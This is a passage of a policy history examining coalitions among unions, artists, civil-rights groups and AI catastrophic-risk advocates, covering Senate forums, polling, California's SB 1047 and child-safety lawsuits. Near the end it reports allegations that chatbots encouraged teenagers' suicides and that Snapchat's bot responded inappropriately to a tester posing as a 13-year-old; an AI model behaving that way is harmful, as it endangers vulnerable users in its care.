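On 6 December Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 guests up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that human-level AI would end in disaster, and their "p(hope)". One guest told Axios it was "kind of surreal". Bourgon gave a double-digit figure. Russell, who had signed the pause letter, refused to give one because he thought the outcome depended on what people decide.

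Russell told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz might fit that description. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, called "AI doomerism" itself a threat because it could lead to rules that stifle innovation. This counts against the charge that extinction warnings advertise AI products, since the people selling or financing AI at this meeting mostly played the danger down. Guests also said the group quickly rejected the theory that companies were raising the alarm to get favorable regulation.

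Two other guests at the forum on distant harms argued for attention to present ones. Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, submitted a statement about auditing algorithmic decisions. Janet Haven, who leads the research institute Data & Society, told senators in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) that hypothetical threats should not distract them from AI's effects on jobs, medical treatment and policing. She argued that fear of nuclear war had been reasonable because people had seen what the bombs did, whereas nobody had comparable evidence about AI. But physicists warned about the bomb before anyone had built one, which weakens the contrast.

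But Haven also made a case to the catastrophic-risk advocates. She wanted Congress to require testing and reporting, and noted that testing had already shown researchers how AI models might help someone make new poisons. She called the option not to use a system that fails its tests "an irreplaceable policy lever for those worried about AI's existential threat". Bourgon also wanted mandatory tests, with the results going to the AI Safety Institute. They differed over what should follow a failed test. Haven's remedy was to stop using the system, which protects a patient or a tenant, but Bourgon thought a sufficiently powerful system might be impossible to control once someone had built it.

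Bourgon told the Washington Examiner that policymakers needed to deal with near-term problems such as election misinformation as well as superintelligence. According to the senators' summary, several guests thought work on short-term harms would give the government better tools for long-term ones. These views were very close to a shared platform, but no joint proposal or follow-up meeting is known to have resulted.

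The AFL-CIO might have been the natural organiser of an alliance. Amanda Ballantyne, the director of its Technology Institute, attended a forum with Tegmark in October and the eighth forum with Bengio, Russell and Bourgon. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, links to statements by 15 of the 17 guests, but not to one by her. The forums were closed, so she may still have spoken at length. But two meetings in six weeks make it harder to argue that the federation and the advocates never met.

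### The Bletchley letter

On 1 November, the day that five unions met the senators to discuss jobs, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit concentrated on the most powerful AI models and on risks such as misuse and loss of control. The government invited about 100 politicians, executives and researchers. The guest list included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety but no trade unions.

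Two days earlier, more than 100 organisations and individuals had criticised the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control over data, organised the letter. The signatories complained that the summit was a closed event, preoccupied with remote existential risks, where the companies responsible for AI would help write the rules. They said it marginalised the people AI affected most, such as workers fired by an algorithm and people profiled by lenders based on their postcode, and that small businesses and artists were being squeezed out.

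The complaint about exclusion was accurate for unions but less so for AI ethics researchers, since the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, were both invited. The letter is also the best evidence that organised labor, not just columnists and scholars, believed the distraction claim in 2023. The AFL-CIO signed it five weeks before Ballantyne attended the forum on doomsday scenarios.

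The letter left room for work on catastrophic risk. Like Haven, its signatories argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. Catastrophic-risk advocates had little to lose by answering that this was a reason to invite unions to Bletchley. They could not have issued the invitations themselves, because the British government ran the summit, but officials who had accepted their warnings might have listened to them about the guest list.

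### The May 2024 roadmap

The four senators' 31-page roadmap encourages Senate committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" legislation but proposes no bill of its own. The table compares what each group asked for with what it got.

| Group | Main requests | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Bargaining rights, limits on monitoring, a say in design | Encourages consultation with workers and unions, and bills on retraining; nothing on bargaining |
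| Writers, artists and performers | Consent and payment for training, control of voice and likeness | Asks committees to consider a law on likeness and whether developers should disclose training data |
| Civil-rights groups | Audits, testing and a ban on discrimination | Says existing civil-rights law must apply to AI, with further rules for high-risk uses "if necessary" |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Licenses, compulsory audits, a chip registry | Encourages companies to test their systems, and asks committees to work out when tests before release should be compulsory |

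Catastrophic-risk advocates also got an acknowledgment that "doomsday scenarios" were a potential threat and a request that committees estimate how likely human-level AI was and how dangerous it would be. None of the four groups got its main demand.

The roadmap was much firmer about money, endorsing at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defense. According to the senators' summary of the second forum, every guest had agreed on this level of spending. The guests included Tegmark, Ballantyne and Derrick Johnson of the NAACP. If the summary is accurate, the clearest agreement on record between a catastrophic-risk advocate, the AFL-CIO and a civil-rights leader was to spend more on AI. Tegmark's own statement had asked for money only for safety research.

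Civil-society groups answered the roadmap with a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. It condemned the roadmap for committing huge sums of public money without a plan for how the spending would serve the public. It also criticised the guest lists. The forum on high-impact uses had heard from the head of Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to the police, but from no critics of police technology, and the national security forum had included no critics of its use against migrants.

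The AFL-CIO was gentler. According to AFSA's *AFL-CIO Emphasizes Role of Unions in AI Future Amid New Senate Framework*, it stressed that workers and their unions had to play a central part in writing the laws that were supposed to follow.

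## Public worry about jobs and about catastrophe in the polls, 2023 to 2026

The senators could leave every group's main demand out of their roadmap partly because few voters were pressing them about AI. Unions and catastrophic-risk advocates would have had more reason to campaign together if the same people held both worries, and many people probably did. A January 2023 poll implies that at least 28% of American adults, give or take a few points, both expected AI to hurt jobs and worried that it could threaten humanity's existence. No published figure for the exact overlap has turned up. But few people thought much about either danger.

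### What people told pollsters in 2023

Answers about jobs were fairly steady. Monmouth University polled 805 adults in January 2023, and 73% said that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. In May, Gallup and Bentley University polled 5,458 adults, and 75% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

Most of this worry was about other people's jobs. The Pew Research Center polled 11,004 adults in December 2022, and 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, though not necessarily a bad one. 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* also reports that people worry more about employment overall than about their own jobs.

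Answers about catastrophe depended much more on the wording. The table gives nine results from 2023. The April results, including YouGov's, come from Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. The June result comes from its follow-up poll by Elsey and Moss (2023). Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) covers the May poll.

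| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, August, voters | AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 83% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, May, 4,415 adults | AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% |
| Rethink Priorities, June, 2,503 adults | Agreed with the extinction statement | 59% |
| Monmouth, January, 805 adults | Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 55% |
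| YouGov, April, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, April, adults | AI is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April, 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Same | At least moderately likely within ten years | 9% |
| Same | AI is the likeliest of several causes of extinction | 4% |

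The highest figure, 83%, comes from a poll that the advocacy group AIPI commissioned, as its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) states. AI Impacts calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda too. But Rethink Priorities also got the three lowest figures, so the sponsor can't be the main explanation for the differences. The word "could" sets a very low bar, because someone who thinks AI could threaten humanity may also think it very unlikely.

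Worry about catastrophe extended beyond labor's usual political allies. According to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. An alliance might therefore have brought unions new supporters, although a union official might have seen those people as opponents.

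Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, studied the 26% of the public who disagreed with the extinction statement. Of these, 36% said other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change. That is about 9% of the public, a much smaller share than the dispute among researchers might suggest.

### How much the two groups could overlap

Two totals do not reveal how many people hold both worries, but they do set limits. If *a*% hold one worry and *b*% hold the other, the overlap cannot exceed the smaller group. And if the two shares add up to more than 100, the excess must consist of people whom the sum has counted twice. So

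max(0, *a* + *b* − 100) ≤ overlap ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

In the Monmouth poll, 73% expected harm to jobs and 55% worried about humanity's existence. Since only 27% did not expect harm to jobs, at least 28% must have held both worries, and at most 55% could have. If the two worries were unrelated, about 40% (73% of 55%) would have held both.

| Shares compared | Smallest overlap | If unrelated | Largest overlap |
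|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023: harm to jobs 73%, threat to existence 55% | 28% | 40% | 55% |
| Gallup, May 2023: fewer jobs 75%; Rethink Priorities, April 2023: extinction within 50 years 22% | 0% | 17% | 22% |
| Polls from 2025: mass unemployment 57%, loss of control about 60% | 17% | 34% | 57% |

The second row combines two separate polls, so it is only a rough guide. When one worry is rare, the totals also reveal little about how many people held both. On those figures, everyone who thought extinction fairly likely could also have been relaxed about jobs. The true overlap was almost certainly larger, because people who expect one harm from AI tend to expect others. Rethink Priorities found that people who expected more harm than good from AI, or who thought extinction likely, also tended to worry about AI more in daily life. In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, reading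 about extinction made people, if anything, slightly more inclined to believe in immediate harms.

### Data that could measure the overlap

Measuring the overlap between worry about jobs and worry about catastrophe requires asking the same people about both and publishing how their answers combine. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, did the first but not the second. In October 2023 they recruited 400 registered US voters online, asked each to rate 18 risks from advanced AI for likelihood and then for impact, and dropped four who failed every attention check.

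Voters used one slider from 0 to 100% to rate the chance of AI causing "a major disruption of the economy, destabilizing labor markets" within ten or twenty years, and another to rate the chance that "AI leads to human extinction" in the same period. The paper doesn't give the number of voters who rated both risks above, say, 50%, but anyone can download the anonymised answers and count them.

It does report correlations between some answers. Voters who thought a global financial meltdown likely also tended to think civilisational catastrophe likely, with a correlation above 0.5. The paper does not single out job disruption and extinction as a pair. Even a strong correlation between them would be ambiguous, because voters who move every slider to the right can produce one without connecting the risks.

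The sample is also less precise than its size suggests, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues had to weight some voters heavily to match the electorate. They estimate that this cut the sample's precision by a factor of 2.8, making it about as informative as a random sample of 141 people. The margin of error is therefore roughly eight points for a share near 50%. Counting the overlap would give a rough answer, but a better one than the limits above.

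Voters in this survey considered existential risks much less likely than economic ones, but much worse if they happened. A poll can therefore show the same people as more worried about jobs or about catastrophe, depending on whether it asks only how likely each risk is or only how bad it would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should spread their efforts across all the kinds of risk, and that this makes the argument over near-term and long-term risks largely irrelevant.

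### Agreement and salience

People can agree with a statement they have never thought about before. Salience is how much an issue matters to them before a pollster raises it. Pollsters measure it by asking people to name problems unprompted, rank problems against one another, or say how often they worry.

Rethink Priorities asked specifically about daily life because YouGov's question about "concern" could have meant several things. In April 2023, it found that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. A month later, 61% told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity's future.

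Two years later, AI was still a low priority for the public. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds that the same people ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That gave unions an advantage, because they could campaign on unemployment, which people already cared about, and present AI as a cause of it, whereas catastrophic-risk advocates first had to persuade people to care about AI.

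The finding that extinction ranks last comes from a separate test in the same paper. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI might get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 1,063 Americans surveyed saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children did nearly as well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

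Transformer overstated the result when it described extinction as last on the public's list of AI concerns "across every demographic". The test compared how compelling people found different messages, and a person who finds the one about jobs more compelling may still fear extinction. Existential risk also ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The ranking depends on wording, since one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

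People in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected their own risk of losing one to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that did best in the test would not necessarily have helped unions bring people out to demonstrate.

Neither job loss nor catastrophe comes first when people choose their own reasons for worrying about AI. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that Americans who thought AI unsafe mostly cited wrong information, malicious use and weak control or regulation. In October 2025 the group Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 concerns, including lost jobs and the copying of artists' work. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, according to Travis M. in *What's scaring people about AI*. Davis (2025), in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, describes a Reuters/Ipsos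 poll from August 2025 in which 77% worried about political chaos and 71% about permanent job losses. Labels for AI-generated content, which artists, AI ethics researchers and catastrophic-risk advocates had all supported, might have suited this public better than a pause or a rule about jobs.

### Polls from 2026

Worry about jobs has changed little. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll with no advocacy sponsor, 70% of adults expected AI to cut job opportunities.

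The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both.

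This is the only such published cross-tabulation found so far, and it compares fear of extinction with the priority voters gave AI, not with fear for jobs. About a third of the voters who gave AI high priority thought extinction likely, hardly more than among voters in general. Because the published figures are rounded, the real share could be anywhere from about 15% to 55%. If a third is right, most of the voters who cared most about AI in 2026 had some other reason. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter can be frightened of AI and still put prices and health care first.

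For most industries, voters in the same poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. This fits the idea that people pay attention to a risk when they see it happening. It also suggests that unions could not have counted on public support for stopping automation everywhere.

Advocates' own polls show much more enthusiasm. For *New Poll* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February and found that 69% favored prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely, with 9% against. Asked to choose between two visions of AI, 80% preferred the one with human control, protection for children, privacy rights and company accountability, and 10% preferred fast progress with few rules.

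This was close to a test of the platform that unions and the institute had endorsed together, but the institute had made the choice easy by setting a list of popular protections against an alternative that offered little an ordinary voter would want. Since 72% wanted AI companies to be responsible for harms, at least 41% must have backed both that and the superintelligence ban. The published results leave out layoffs and bargaining rights, so it is unknown how many of those respondents also wanted what unions wanted.

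The AI Policy Institute kept polling, surveying 1,007 likely voters in June, according to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026). That month Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026), which cites the institute, put support for formal review of advanced models at 68%. Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and the Harris Poll, which are not AI advocacy groups, got a similar figure, with 74% of voters wanting a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

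Such an agency already had majority support in 2023. Monmouth found 55% in favor of a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and three months later Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70%. Such a regulator might have suited both Castillo's nurses and Tegmark, and it was more popular than a pause, which 51% supported in the same Rethink Priorities poll.

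### Members and officials

National polls provide almost no information about the people who would have had to cooperate. A sample of 2,444 adults contains on average about 117 members of AFL-CIO unions, too few to measure their views to within nine percentage points. It contains one or two of SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members and probably no striking screenwriters. A union considering an alliance in 2023 would have needed to poll its own members, and no such poll about extinction has turned up.

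Polls also can't show how people would have reacted to a campaign. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. Votes on data centers in 2026 are a better test of what people will do about AI, but they came too late to guide anyone in 2023.

The polls make fear of public ridicule a less likely explanation for the missing coalition, because a union leader who endorsed the extinction statement in June 2023 would have been agreeing with 59% of adults. A better explanation is that most people worried only a little about the danger, so the groups' members were unlikely to demand an alliance over it. That left the decision to a small number of officials and organisers, whom no pollster interviewed.

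## California's SB 1047 and its Hollywood supporters, 2024

In September 2024 the officers of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union whose strike had ended ten months earlier, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill to keep the largest AI models from helping to cause mass deaths. One of the bill's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The campaign for the bill was the first large test of whether catastrophic-risk advocates, unions and artists could work together.

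### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and any others that could perform about as well. The largest existing models had probably used about a tenth as many operations. A covered model would cost at least $100 million, more than 160 times the computing cost of the first Stable Diffusion.

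Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to make one of these disasters much easier to cause:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
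- other threats to public safety of similar severity

A developer that could not rule these out had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write a safety plan and test the model after training. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million.

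None of these duties concerned pay, bargaining, discrimination or consent to training. The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and required large developers and cloud companies to publish their prices.

### The sponsors and their first supporters

In California, an outside organization can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. Three groups sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund based its case on the extinction statement. Encode Justice, a youth group, argued that the bill only demanded what leading companies already did voluntarily. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic justice, was more worried about Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It told the committee that these companies controlled the computing power and large models that smaller firms needed,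 and that public prices would stop them from favoring their partners.

The price rules gave an economic-justice group its own reason to support the bill without weakening any safety duty. The Future of Life Institute took up a complaint that critics had made against its own side in 2023. It warned that regulatory capture could result if CalCompute relied on private donations, probably from the companies the bill regulated.

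In April, 38 other organisations supported the bill. Most were AI safety groups or start-ups, and the only labor body was a district council of the Iron Workers. By the end of September, the sponsors listed five labor organisations as supporters: SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the service employees' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW and the California Federation of Labor Unions (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The list does not include the Writers Guild or the Teamsters, but it does not show whether either opposed the bill or kept silent.

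### Why the new allies joined

Some of these groups had already found common ground on deepfakes. In February 2024 Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who worked on extinction risk, organised an open letter called *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. The signatories wanted criminal penalties for people who knowingly make or spread harmful deepfakes, and liability for software developers whose safeguards are too easy to get around. Bengio signed, as did Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. Catastrophic-risk advocates wanted the same kind of developer liability for much larger accidents.

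Deepfakes also helped persuade SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women (NOW) to support SB 1047. Their letters to Newsom appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (11 September 2024). SAG-AFTRA wrote that it knew AI's dangers "all too well" from sexual deepfakes of its members and the theft of their likenesses. It then endorsed tests for different dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. NOW cited experts' warnings and argued that the harm would fall disproportionately on women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Fund Her, which raises money for progressive women candidates, feared that legislators would act too late, as they had on social media.

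On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures published their own letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign* (2024) lists Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, among the signatories. The signatories thanked Newsom for signing two bills on digital replicas the week before, and wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, SAG-AFTRA had never before supported an AI bill outside its own industry. The union was then tracking 18 other bills, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

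The comedian Adam Conover, who had helped negotiate for the Writers Guild during its strike, endorsed the bill. He dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but he thought the billionaires who ran the industry were causing real risks. People could therefore accept most of the criti-hype charge and still support a catastrophic-risk bill, because it would restrain companies they already distrusted.

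### Who made the approach

The sponsors openly looked for allies. In mid-September they put up a page, *Help spread the word!*, asking creators and influencers to post videos for the bill and offering talking points or a draft script. Another page, *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, had a form for organisations to add their names to a letter of support. Hardly any catastrophic-risk advocates are known to have made such requests in 2023.

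The bill's sponsors were less involved in producing the Hollywood letter. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge anonymously that one of the signatories wrote it. It is unclear who first contacted SAG-AFTRA or NOW, but the actors' union asked its members for support on 10 September, the day before its letter became public.

Accountable Tech, which had asked its readers to back the striking writers in 2023, sponsored a petition for SB 1047 that gathered over 7,000 signatures. Another 4,000 or so people phoned the governor's office. The sponsors also claimed that 77% of California voters, or about 17 million people, supported the bill. If so, roughly one in 4,000 supporters called, which is consistent with polls showing that AI was a low priority for voters.

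The clearest example of a combined demand is a letter dated 19 September, published by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024), one of the groups Remmelt Ellen had talked to about lawsuits in 2023. NAVA and other organisations asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill to make developers publish information about their training data. Karla Ortiz had asked the US Senate for much the same disclosure the year before.

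### Opponents and groups that stayed out

Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters opposing the bill, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned hard against it. Their threat to leave California made little sense, since the bill covered any large developer doing business there. Garrison Lovely, who wrote both *Verge* articles, argued in *The Nation* that the industry's leaders wanted regulation only until someone tried to regulate them (Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).

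Trade associations borrowed an argument AI ethics researchers had made against the extinction statement. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), they called the harms "theoretical" and quoted academic research that found no existential threat in language models. Raji and Whittaker had doubted such threats because they wanted stricter rules on existing AI, while the trade associations wanted fewer rules.

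Defenders of open-source AI had a stronger objection, that the early bill could hold developers responsible for changes they had no way to prevent. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to run or change cannot take it back, but that version of the bill counted dangerous abilities that appeared only after an outsider had modified the model. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, predicted that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on companies that keep their models private.

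Researchers were divided over the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that it would hurt open-source and academic work without addressing bias or deepfakes. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable but told Fortune (2024) that the drafting was mistaken. Critics also attacked the sponsors' ties to effective altruism, as others had attacked the Future of Life Institute's longtermism.

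Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that had backed other AI bills that session, called SB 1047 "a tough call". The Transparency Coalition, which wanted disclosure of training data, at first thought the bill fair-minded. But on 23 August its founders, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), wrote in *California SB 1047* that lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". The sponsors' press release does not list AI Now, DAIR or the Algorithmic Justice League among the bill's supporters. It is unclear whether they declined or nobody asked them.

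### The August amendments

Wiener weakened the bill several times, most significantly in mid-August. The table compares the April version with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that reached Newsom.

| Subject | April version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Certify, under penalty of perjury, that the model has no hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters and publish a safety plan; no perjury |
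| State oversight | A new division in the technology department | A nine-member board with less power |
| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or during an imminent threat |
| Models that others modify | Original developer answers for abilities that outsiders add | Anyone who spends more than $10 million modifying a model becomes responsible for it |
| Disasters covered | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage and similar threats | Essentially the same |

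Industry pressure was the main cause of the amendments to the bill. According to The Verge, Wiener made one round directly in response to complaints from Anthropic, which then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The sponsors could then cite a leading developer's assessment, but the changes won over few other opponents. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged that the changes were substantial but still objected to what remained.

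At least one change strengthened the bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that she had helped add whistleblower protections because company insiders felt silenced by non-disclosure agreements. Unions also had reason to want such protections after the Google chatbot rater Ed Stackhouse was dismissed, though no record shows that they asked for them in this bill.

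Barnett and Leicht had warned that allies would dilute the demands of catastrophic-risk advocates, but this did not happen with SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA and NOW asked for no clause on replicas or women's rights, and the bill covered the same disasters as before. This is a weak test of the warning, though, because both letters became public in September, after the legislature had passed the final text on 28 and 29 August. By then Newsom could only accept or reject the bill. An ally that joins while legislators are still writing can ask for more, as Economic Security California Action's interest in the price rules suggests.

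### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor, 2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size and cost. He argued that this would give the public false confidence, since smaller specialised systems could also be dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

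Industry associations had made the same point about small models in April. AI ethics researchers and civil-rights groups also preferred rules that depended on how people used AI. Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would have required companies to assess automated decisions for discrimination, but it died in the legislature that August, so Newsom could call for rules based on use without having to sign any. Wiener complained that Newsom faulted SB 1047 for going both too far and not far enough, and that Newsom's office had not raised these points in time to amend the bill.

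The governor had also hinted at a simpler reason in an interview with Salesforce's founder, Marc Benioff, when he worried about the state's lead in AI and distinguished "demonstrable" risks from "hypothetical" ones. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he signed AB 2013, the other bill in the voice actors' letter, which dealt with training data and addressed an existing complaint.

SAG-AFTRA did better with its own bills. Newsom went to its Los Angeles headquarters to sign AB 2602, which requires performers' informed consent to digital replicas, and AB 1836, which protects dead performers' voices and likenesses (SAG-AFTRA). Some Hollywood signatories suspected that he had staged the ceremony to make a later veto of SB 1047 easier. A less cynical explanation is that the outcomes may have differed because the studios had already accepted consent for replicas in the 2023 contract, while the AI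 companies were still fighting SB 1047.

The Senate had passed the final bill by 30 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 48 to 16. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, so the Assembly was six votes short. Legislators had not overridden a veto in more than forty years, and there is no sign that they tried to override this one. Still, a union with members in every district could have helped the bill more in the Assembly in August than a celebrity's letter to the governor could in September.

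The campaign is good evidence that large unions were willing to support a catastrophic-risk measure within a year of the strikes, but weaker evidence of what they would have done during them. In 2023 advocates had a pause letter and a one-sentence statement that company heads had signed. In 2024 they had a bill that most of those companies opposed, and SAG-AFTRA had already secured its contract. NOW stayed on the sponsors' side after the veto, which Nunes condemned in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* as a failure to make technology companies pay for the harm they cause. Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025.

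## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws, and child-safety groups, 2025

Child-safety groups became some of the catastrophic-risk advocates' most useful allies in 2025, when Congress nearly stopped states from enforcing laws like the one Wiener was then writing. In 2023 the two groups had hardly dealt with each other.

### What child-safety groups wanted in 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove online images of child sexual abuse, confirmed its first AI-generated examples in the summer of 2023. It asked Sunak to make such images the top priority at Bletchley, but the charity and the Home Office held a separate event on them in London two days before the summit. According to its *AI must be a force for good and not a threat* (2023), the charity had examined more than 11,000 AI images from one dark-web forum in a month, and almost 3,000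 of them broke British law. Twenty-seven organisations signed a pledge to tackle such images, including Stability AI, which Andersen and Getty were then suing.

In the US, Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents, also worked with the developers. In September 2023 it announced a "nutrition" label for AI products, with OpenAI among the first companies to take part (Common Sense Media, 2023). Four months later it partnered with OpenAI on guidelines for teenagers and families (THE Journal, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, 2024). Both organisations needed the companies' cooperation, so they were unlikely to join a campaign to halt OpenAI's training. The pause letter also offered them little, because abusers were using existing image generators.

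The Center for Humane Technology was one of two other groups that worked on both kinds of danger. In its talk *The AI Dilemma* (2023), given on 9 March, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin connected the harms of social media with the race to build AI. The next day Harris publicised what Snapchat's chatbot had told Raskin, who had signed up posing as a 13-year-old girl. A letter from Senator Bennet on generative AI and young people cites the test (Office of Senator Bennet, 2024).

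The youth group Encode Justice went further on 25 October 2023, when it joined the Future of Life Institute in asking Congress for licenses covering both general-purpose AI and risky uses of narrower systems. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), rejected the "false choice" between present harms and catastrophic threats. This is the clearest exception to the 2023 separation between catastrophic-risk advocates and other groups, but Encode Justice was a student group that had started with algorithmic bias. No similar letter with a parents' organisation has turned up.

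### Parents sue the chatbot companies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of the company's role-playing chatbots. Two Texas families sued the company in December. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

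These suits brought child-safety groups into conflict with AI developers, eventually including OpenAI. The parents blamed the design of the products. Catastrophic-risk advocates similarly complained that companies released systems without making them safe, although the advocates had far larger disasters in mind.

Garcia relied on state law, and on 21 May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed. The same day, Common Sense Media (2025) published a letter against a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. It had organised the letter with Encode AI (formerly Encode) and two other groups that campaign for young people, and 77 organisations signed it. Garcia's case could have influenced the vote on the ban, but the Raines' case could not, because they sued after Congress had dropped it.

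### The ban and its opponents

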